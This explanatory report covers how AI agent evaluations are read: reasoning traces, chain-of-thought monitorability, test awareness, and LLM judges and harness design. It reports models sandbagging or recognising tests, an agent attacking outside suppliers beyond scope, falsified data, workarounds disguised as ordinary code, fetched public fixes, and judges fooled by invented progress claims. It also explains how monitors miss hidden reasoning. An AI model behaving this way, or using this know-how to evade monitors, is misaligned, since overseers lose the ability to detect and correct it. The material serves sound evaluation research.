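Screenshots and tool logs can show that the agent typed 48,250 over the formula in C7, but not whether it overlooked the formula or noticed it and decided that nobody would check. Many current models write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before they answer or act, and this trace can sometimes settle such a question.

### Raw traces, summaries and no access

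A model writes its reasoning trace the same way as its answer, one word fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on the text before it. The trace therefore serves as working memory, where the model can write down a subtotal, for instance, and use it a few lines later. But the trace is not a recording of the model's internal computation, some of which never appears in words.

Some companies give evaluators the raw trace. Others provide only a summary, usually written by another model, or nothing at all.

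| What the evaluator receives | Example from the spreadsheet run | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | A remark that the checker probably reads only the value, so a typed number will do | The model wrote this before it acted | Whether the remark drove the action |
| Summary | A line that the model considered how to correct the total | The model's general approach | Whether the summary dropped the remark about the checker |
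| No trace | The typed number and the closing message | What the agent did | Whether it overlooked the formula or ignored it |

A remark's absence from a summary is weak evidence that it was absent from the trace. A passing remark such as "this may be a test" is unimportant to the task, so a good summary might well omit it. An evaluator who counts such remarks in summaries is therefore partly measuring what the summariser tends to leave out.

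### The same behaviour, read differently

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test. The context implied that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5, deliberately underperformed in such a situation. GPT-5.5 did not underperform, and answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on a task that rewarded it for scoring below 50%.

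In 52% of the samples that gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to sandbag, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% without the incentive. OpenAI reports that in some traces the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". An evaluator who saw only the answers would conclude that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag. With the reasoning, the evaluator can see that the model may have answered honestly because it always would, or because it recognised a test of honesty.

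Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without such signs, GPT-5.5 still got about 99.2% of those samples right, assuming that each sample counts equally. So the model did not generally underperform when it didn't mention the test. This is reassuring only if a model that recognises a test usually writes that down.

OpenAI used traces in a similar way to compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from its staff's work, using simulated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have behaved better only because it suspected a test more often. When OpenAI excluded the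 tasks where either model mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer violations.

Reasoning can also make an action look worse. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, and it often went ahead anyway. From the actions alone, the 60 attacks could be misunderstandings.

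The same traces also suggest a milder reading, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the runs are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. UK AISI has not yet established how much this reasoning affected Astra's behaviour.

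### The right grid from the wrong rule

An evaluator without access to the trace can ask the model to explain its answer. When Mitchell's group did this with the ConceptARC puzzles, people stated the intended rule more often than the models did. The models gave their rules in their answers, not in their reasoning traces.

In the full study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids, mostly because the rules were missing or unclear. About 91% of the human rules they could classify were the intended ones.

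In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The rule fits every example and happened to give the right answer, but it depends on the digits that stand for the colours. An evaluator who saw only the grid would not have known this.

The models' rules matched their grids in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, but a rule made up afterwards could also match. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare. A rule therefore describes one attempt better than it describes a model's usual method.

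A behavioural test can check a stated rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Claude's rule would fail on any grid where the middle colour did not have the second-smallest digit. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24% of the puzzles. A single grid can overestimate understanding, but requiring all ten may underestimate it, because a model that fails one grid might have the right rule and slip in applying it.

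### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually another language model, can work out some property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning or other records. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning includes what produced the answer. If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. Reasoning can also be faithful but too garbled for a monitor to interpret.

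OpenAI's suite contains three types of test. In an intervention test, the evaluator changes something, for example by adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor looks for a property that a grader can check independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

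The suite scores monitors with a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the behaviour that the monitor does not flag. If an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs, the TPR is the share of those 20 that the monitor flags, and the TNR is the share of the other 80 that it does not flag.

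| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs left alone | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads reasoning and actions | 15 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 87% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 |
| Reads actions only | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80% | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| Never flags anything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

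Unlike accuracy, g-mean² distinguishes the actions-only monitor from one that never flags anything, but it doesn't account for how common the behaviour is. If the agent cheated in only 10 of 10,000 runs, the best monitor in the table would catch seven or eight of those 10 and raise 999 false alarms, yet its g-mean² would still be 0.675.

Intervention tests also need a way to establish whether the hint had any effect. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a medical question 30 times, then another 30 times with the patient's own guess at the diagnosis added. The model gives that diagnosis in 6 of the first 30 runs and 21 of the second 30. The estimated effect of the hint is the difference between the two rates:

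TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

About 6 of the 21 answers would probably have been the same without the hint, so the hint accounts for about 15, though nobody can tell which ones.

If a hint has no effect, there is nothing for the monitor to detect. OpenAI used to keep every question where the estimated effect was above zero, but about half of the questions where the hint does nothing will have a positive estimate by chance. Guan and colleagues now split the samples at random, using 60% to check that the effect exceeds zero by at least 1.96 standard errors and the rest to score the monitor. If they used the same samples for both steps, the questions that passed the check would tend to be those with exaggerated effects.

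This correction undid one of OpenAI's findings. As one model trained, its monitorability on a sandbagging test had seemed to fall. The researchers suspected noise, and inspection of the samples supported this. By that stage the model was mostly giving ordinary wrong answers, so there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect. Under the new method, so few questions qualify that OpenAI does not report a score.

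Papers from other groups have also adopted g-mean², including *OwlSight* (2026), which trains small models as monitors, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). Their scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's, because the tests, monitors and rules for excluding weak hints differ.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

OpenAI gives monitors different parts of the same run. All receive the inputs, but one also gets the reasoning, another gets the actions and outputs, and a third gets all of these. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 and for Astra, monitors with the reasoning did substantially better on average than those without it, and longer reasoning generally made detection easier.

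The size of this advantage depends on the behaviour. If an agent deletes a customer database, a monitor can recognise that from the tool log. But a wrong answer on a test looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to, so a monitor without the reasoning has little evidence of which happened.

A model's actions are sometimes more informative than its written reasoning. In one test, OpenAI instructed models to sabotage a reconstruction of some of its systems and to conceal this from the monitors. Monitors that received the actions detected significantly more of the sabotage than monitors that received only the reasoning. A specialised monitor that was tuned to miss as little as possible and given the full record caught almost all of the sabotage.

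### What the reasoning leaves out

In one of OpenAI's intervention tests, the hint is a patient's self-diagnosis. GPT-5.5's reasoning often raised the possibility that the self-diagnosis was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. The monitor reasonably concluded that the model hadn't used it. Over many runs, however, the model chose the patient's diagnosis more often when it had been mentioned. OpenAI attributes this to less faithful reasoning. A reader could not have found the influence in a single trace, because it appears only in a comparison of runs with and without the hint.

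Monitors can also make the opposite mistake. In a related test, GPT-5.5 considered a diagnosis and seemed to reject it, but the monitor treated it as the final answer. OpenAI counts this as a failure of the monitor. Such cases were rare, and monitorability on that test remained at 96%.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). They found high monitorability in several leading models of the time. But a convincing medical argument could score well on both measures even if the patient's guess had influenced the answer. The researchers present their method as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

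A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised a section on reasoning about grading and monitoring to emphasise that it counts only what the model puts into words. How much an evaluator can infer from a trace that doesn't mention a test depends on how often an aware model would mention it, and nobody knows that rate for GPT-5.5 or Astra. Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance that the model recognises the test at 50%, and that an unaware model never mentions one. If an aware model mentions the test 80% of the time, a trace without any mention lowers the probability of awareness to about 17%. If an aware model mentions it only 20% of the time, the probability is still about 44%.

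This uncertainty also affects favourable results. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a lower reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could compare Astra's rate of voiced awareness only with GPT-5.5's, which was 27.7% at the lower setting.

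### Why monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning. Monitors given the full record or only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra.

Most of the drop came from shorter traces. Astra writes less, leaves its reasoning empty or nearly empty more often, and frequently omits or plays down the evidence a monitor needs. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of the same length. The drop still matters because an evaluator has to work with whatever Astra writes.

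Length explains only part of the difference, because on the test with the patient's self-diagnosis, and on another about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's. Its reasoning gave a plausible argument that didn't rely on the added information, even though that information had influenced its answer. Astra's wording also made it harder to monitor. On coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, it often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol tended to say it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra necessarily does this deliberately.

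The improvement for actions-only monitors is only partly encouraging. In two tests it was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. In two more, the difference arose mainly because monitors made mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether models can control their reasoning on request, for example by using only lowercase letters. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to keep incriminating remarks out of it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, even monitors built to detect sandbagging could miss it. These results show what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI's other tests suggest it breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

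### Useful now, fragile later

The case for relying on traces is that they already reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI uses them to find cheating in training and in its internal use of agents, and Guan and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. Hard tasks should also leave evidence, because if a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, a monitor can read them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

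However, Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites UK AISI results suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased during training, and OpenAI does not yet know why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. If future models show similar declines in monitorability, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

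Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that had already called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile". The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably no longer do what companies now rely on it to do. Fortune (2026) reports a further concern about Astra's design, which processes information in internal loops. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune quotes were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

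The two views disagree mainly about how long models will need to write down the reasoning that matters. They agree that developers should not train models to produce innocent-looking traces. In its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding this. METR also warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

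## Do automatic detectors and judges read the record correctly?

METR can count signs of misbehaviour only if a reader or a program finds them in the record. Automatic detectors and LLM judges do most of this reading, and they are hard to check because that requires knowing what really happened in each run. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, avoided this problem by giving agents a calculator that was sometimes wrong.

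### One wrong product, three labels

The agents solved school word problems. Their instructions told them to use the calculator for arithmetic but did not warn them about errors. Each call had a 15% chance of returning a false result. A false whole number was off by one or two, or had two neighbouring digits swapped. The software stored both the true and the false result, so the researchers could compare them with the value the model used next and its final answer. Each of eight models attempted 500 problems twice.

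In a pilot run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 entered 2 × 3 into the calculator, which returned 5. The model used 6 in its next step without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and its final answer was right.

| Detector | What it looks for | Label for this run | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A final number that matches the gold answer | Correct | The tool failed along the way |
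| Verification | A second call with the same calculation | No re-check | The model corrected the value without the tool |
| Propagation | The false or the true value in later steps | Replaced, so the error did not spread | How the model arrived at 6 |

All three detectors followed their rules, but reporting only the verification label would make the agent look careless, and reporting only the correctness label would hide that anything had gone wrong. Adeniji and colleagues call this behaviour a silent tool-output override. Depending on the model, it accounted for 10% to 85% of the false results whose later use the detector could trace. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 57%.

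These shares are approximate. The detector counts a replacement as silent if the model's next two thoughts contain none of 19 phrases that suggest it noticed a problem, and some companies don't return the model's reasoning. Two people who checked a sample confirmed 75% and 87% of the flagged cases, and the detector had found an estimated 50% to 71% of the real cases.

A silent correction is harmless in a word problem, but if the tool returned a bank balance, the user would have no sign that the agent's figure differed from the bank's.

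### Seven ways to get a label wrong

Adeniji and colleagues sort the measurement problems they found into seven classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector blind spot | The rule has no label for what happened | A silent override counts as "no re-check" |
| Parser loss | The software fails to extract a usable answer | Llama 3.1 70B left out the required answer line in 25 chemistry runs, 17 of which stated the right value in prose |
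| Inapplicable question | The record cannot answer the detector's question | After 12 of 17 false results, the pilot detector found neither value in gpt-oss-20b's later steps |
| Formatting sensitivity | Notation hides a match | The software read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, and missed a false 142 that the model had reused |
| Instrument assumption | Evaluators trust a component that nobody has checked | A server returned tool calls as plain text, which ended the runs |
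| Rate uncertainty | One run's result passes for a stable fact | When gpt-oss-20b repeated 432 questions under identical conditions, 8% of its answers changed between right and wrong |
| Censoring | A step limit or server failure ends a run, which then counts as an ordinary failure | Nemotron 3 Ultra was right in 83.1% of all runs, but in 95.3% of those where it gave an answer |

The classes overlap. When the researchers later extended the propagation detector to recognise values inside longer expressions and in the model's text, the number of undecidable cases fell from 12 to 2. The record had already contained the information needed to decide the other ten.

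Some of these faults are large enough to reverse a conclusion. On chemistry questions with no false results, gpt-oss-20b appeared to score 52%, but it scored 97% when the researchers excluded the runs that the server had broken.

Even accurate labels can mislead an evaluator who compares the wrong runs. Nemotron's runs with at least one false calculator result were about 26 percentage points less accurate than its runs with none. But a struggling agent calls the calculator more often and so gets more false results. Adeniji and colleagues therefore compared runs by whether the first call returned a false result, which depends only on chance, and the gap shrank to 8.4 points.

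### Why verification is hard to label

One of the researchers reviewed 90 pilot runs by hand. The verification detector matched the reviewer on 67 of 81 comparable runs, or 83%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29 because real checks were rare. The published counts imply that the detector reported a check in 16 runs and the reviewer confirmed only 4 of them. All 12 false alarms occurred because the detector counts any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model is stuck in a loop. The detector also missed two runs in which the model explained why a result was wrong but did not recalculate it.

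Two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen runs, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. A better program alone can't fix this, because people reading the same steps don't agree on what counts as verification. The definition needs boundary rules like those in a coding manual.

A verification rate also depends on the task. Adeniji and colleagues gave five of the models chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules and calculating with them. The agents had a search tool, a retrieval tool and the same calculator, and each call again had a 15% chance of returning a false result.

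| Model | Used the calculator's false result: arithmetic | Used it: chemistry | Repeated the false calculation: arithmetic | Repeated it: chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 72% | 41% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 22% | 69% | 0% |

A model can easily tell that 2 × 3 is not 5, but it has no such check on a sum of molecular energies, and even less basis for checking a retrieved value. Of the 702 false retrieved values that the detector could trace, the agents used 681. They repeated only 2 of 718 false lookups. The size of the calculator effect is uncertain because most of the chemistry errors were shifts of 5%, which are harder to notice than a wrong digit in a small number. But the direction is clear enough to rule out treating verification as a fixed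 trait of a model.

When search results were false, most models seldom used the wrong molecule, often because they had skipped the search result and passed the molecule's name straight to the retrieval tool. This could be mistaken for good error detection.

### Can more information make a verdict worse?

Judges can also go wrong because they receive too much information, unlike the detectors above, whose rules covered too little of what happened. Psychologists deal with this in human coders by masking (or blinding), which means withholding any information that could bias their verdict. For example, a coder who scores play sessions from before and after a treatment should not know which is which, because someone who expects improvement may see it in an ambiguous gesture. The coder still gets the whole recording, because masking only withholds things that are not evidence of the behaviour,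 such as the hypothesis, the outcome or another coder's score.

In the calculator study, the first reviewer could see the detectors' labels and confirmed them all in one step for 67 of the 90 runs. The reviewer and the detector agreed on whether the agent had recovered from a false result in all 19 comparable runs. Two later annotators, who could not see the labels, always agreed with each other but disagreed with the detector in 3 of 20 runs and 1 of 18. Seeing the labels may have inflated the first reviewer's agreement with the detector. However, that reviewer had also chosen which runs to review, and the researchers had used the review to improve the detector.

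Language models are open to the same influence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that had the full record and could also run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it, depending on the judge and the type of task.

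In one case, the judge queried a database and confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows, as instructed. It then failed the run because, according to the note, some requirements were unmet. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, as classified by another language model, the judge likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps, perhaps partly because ambiguous runs take longer to investigate.

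With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a note that asserted an error had far more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. Evaluators who have to pass on a suspicion should therefore phrase it as a question.

Earlier reviewers are often right, so hiding their verdicts from a judge can deprive it of useful information. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures prevented some harmful reversals but also blocked helpful corrections. Evaluators can avoid this trade-off by having the judge reach its own verdict first, then comparing it with the earlier one.

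### Fluent conversations and known outcomes

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated callers to test the language model inside a telephone agent. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues warn that when one judge sees everything, a fluent transcript sways its verdict on tool use, and knowing the intended outcome affects its rating of the conversation. They therefore divide the judging and mask part of the record from each judge.

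| Grader | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Tool calls, their inputs and their results | Whether the agent made the right calls, with the right values, in the right order |
| Scenario judge | Instructions, transcript, tool events, and the program's findings without its verdicts | Whether the caller gave consent, and whether the agent's claims match the tool results |
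| Conversation judge | Transcript and instructions, but no goal, expected actions or task score | Whether the agent remembered what the caller said and replied sensibly |

The warning helps explain the design, but the published results don't measure how much a single judge would be swayed. They show that the separate scores carry different information. Three models scored within half a point of each other on the task, but their conversation scores spanned 18 points. One of them, GPT-5.2, said nothing to the caller during 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls.

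Each grader's restricted view also limits what it can detect. The conversation judge would probably rate a polite but false confirmation highly because it can't check the confirmation against the tool result. The design works only because the scenario judge can make that check.

### The agent's own account of the run

An agent's stated reasoning is harder to mask. It can help a judge interpret a click, but it also contains the agent's claims about its own success. The errors in *AgentRewardBench* showed that judges of web agents sometimes repeat such claims, but those runs also differed in many other ways.

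*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent's reasoning on judges' verdicts. It used a language model to rewrite the reasoning in 800 web runs and left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the reasoning. In one run, the user wanted a hotel package starting on 30 March, and the agent clicked on 31 March. The original reasoning gave 30 March as the aim. The rewritten reasoning claimed that the website had confirmed that date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

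The researchers tested nine judges and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that a judge passes. For GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V, invented reports of progress raised this rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone without new claims raised it by about 5 to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were less affected, but reasoning that attributed problems to the website still raised Claude's rate by 7.8 points, a relative increase of about half. Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs could differ widely in how much the rewriting affected them.

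Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it received screenshots and by 17.5 points when it received written descriptions instead, so difficulty reading images explains only part of the increase.

The rewriting was deliberate, so these figures show how far a judge can be misled, not how often agents mislead one. In a smaller test with live agents, two agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

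Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. But the judges that accepted the fewest failed runs also rejected the most successful ones. Removing the reasoning altogether also made o4-mini recognise about 13 percentage points fewer of the successful runs. The researchers conclude that such remedies mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure. Im's strongest judge likewise became too strict when it received the policy document.

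### Making a judge show its evidence

Mishra and colleagues require both of their judges to cite a message or tool event for each judgement. If the scenario judge claims that the agent broke a rule, it must also quote the rule word for word from the agent's instructions. A program checks that the scenario judge's citations and quotations exist. If they don't, the judge gets one more attempt, and the software discards its response if that attempt also fails.

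This prevents a judge from inventing evidence, but not from misreading it. In the hotel run, a judge could cite the agent's claim to have selected 30 March, because that message is in the record. A stricter rule would accept only an action, a screenshot or a tool result as evidence of success, but it would not have helped the judge that confirmed the 200 rows. That judge had already found the right evidence when it deferred to the note.

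Like human coders, judges need a code for cases that the record doesn't settle. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that builds multiplayer games to elicit behaviours such as betrayal, sabotage and covert coordination. Its language-model judges can answer yes, no or "insufficient evidence". Programs also check what they can from the state of the game, such as whether a player received a reward. If these checks find the behaviour, it counts as present. Otherwise the language model's verdict stands, because a program can easily miss behaviour that takes place in conversation.

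Of 3,060 games, 2,687 received a usable label. The share without one was 5% for sabotage games and 27% for covert coordination games. Players who try to hide a behaviour are likely to leave unclear evidence of it, so the labelled games may not represent the rest.

The extra answer also helps only if later calculations keep it separate from the others. Gu and colleagues report that at least one model attempted covert coordination in 8 of 24 scenarios, or 33%. But five of the 24 had no usable label, and the 33% counts them as scenarios without an attempt. Among the 19 with usable labels, the share is 42%.

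### Testing the judge before trusting it

Evaluators usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human labels. In Gu and colleagues' sample, a judge with a general rubric matched the human label in 49 of 57 existing games (86%) and 48 of 54 newly generated ones (89%). Two people agreed in 85% and 79% of the games they both labelled, so the judge agreed with a person about as often as another person did. Judges with rubrics written for each game cost more and did no better, at 77% and 83%, mainly because of mistakes in building them.

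Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is, just as it can with human coders, so some published figures are hard to interpret. For example, *ParaAgent* (2026), which uses a judge's verdicts to train agents, reports that its judge matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness.

*AgentLTL* (2026) shows how far raw agreement and kappa can diverge. A judge and a programmed rule each decided whether tool results supported the claims in 1,917 answers. They agreed on 77.6%, but kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%. The paper attributes the disagreement to the judge treating the rule's condition as necessary but not sufficient. If so, nearly every answer the judge accepted should also have passed the rule, and the two would have agreed on about 85%. But the published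 figures imply that fewer than four in ten of the answers the judge accepted passed the rule, so the two were apparently measuring different things.

Another approach is to build test cases whose correct labels are known in advance. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a scripted agent whose runs are correct by design, so any fault a judge reports in a clean run is a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues made nine pairs of calls that differed in one planted defect, such as missing consent or a false claim of success, and had the judges score each call three times. The task verdicts were as expected in all 36 cases, and all 15 ratings of the defective conversations matched the intended score. But 5 of 12 ratings that the defect should not have affected also changed. One flaw can reasonably affect two qualities, but the judge might also be marking down the whole conversation after finding a single fault.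 Nine planted defects are too few to show how the judges perform on the full benchmark, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' scores with masked human ratings.

Evaluators can also test a detector by changing the scenario. Suppose a detector looks for unrequested edits by searching the spreadsheet agent's log for calls to the tool that writes cells, and it flags 40 of 100 runs. The evaluator then adds to the instructions that the company reviews every such call, and the detector flags only 10. The agent may have become more careful, or it may now be making the same edits through a script, which the detector would miss.

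To find out, someone who doesn't know which runs included the warning compares each workbook before and after the run. If this person finds unrequested edits in 40 of the original runs and 38 of the new ones, the warning changed how the agent made its edits but barely changed how often it made them. Without comparing the workbooks, the evaluator would have reported that the warning cut unrequested edits by three quarters. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would show whether any added text has this effect.

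## How does the design of the test software shape the behaviour observed?

A warning added to the instructions is a small change to a test. The software around an agent has much larger effects, because it determines what the model receives, what it can do and when it has to stop. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes this as a loop. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ, and the software repeats

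cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

until a stopping rule T(sₜ) ends the run. C builds the context, which is the text the model receives. The model π responds with an action aₜ, and U carries it out and returns an observation oₜ and a new state. The model never receives the state itself, only what C selects from it, so the same model can behave very differently if C, U or T changes.

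The table applies the main design choices to the spreadsheet task.

| Design choice | What it can bring out | What it can prevent or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | With a tool for running scripts, whether the agent edits cells by an unusual route | Without a tool for reading formulas, any skill at tracing the error |
| Memory | Whether the agent still obeys "change nothing else" late in a long run | Whether an extra edit was disobedience, if the software had deleted the instruction |
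| Token and step limits | What the agent achieves at a given cost | A correction the agent would have made a few steps later |
| Retries | Whether the agent can finish after a failed save | How it reacts to a failed save, if the software retries for it |
| Simulated user | Whether the agent asks before changing a doubtful cell | With no user, what the agent would do with an answer |
| Grading trigger | A correct workbook that the agent submits | A correct workbook that it leaves without submitting |
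| Logging | Who changed which cell, and when | Any change that the log omits or credits to the wrong party |

### Tools

Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. A tool can also reveal behaviour that evaluators could not otherwise observe. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and gives models no extra tools by default. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes runs in another scaffold, where Astra could execute code. Astra wrote its own programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

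Other tools let models take shortcuts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults whose fixes are public. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network. This was sensible for measuring repair skills, but the offline runs can't show whether a model would cheat if it had the chance.

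Evaluators may also blame a model for a fault in its environment. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared five scaffolds around the model Kimi-K3. Several of them started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. An evaluator who read transcripts from only one of these scaffolds might have concluded that the model was careless. Kimi-K3 also tended to write out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix and later abandon it, but the paper attributes this habit to the model and the task.

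### Memory

ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups and published both results on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary.

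| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

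ARC Prize does not average its scores over several runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that set-up.

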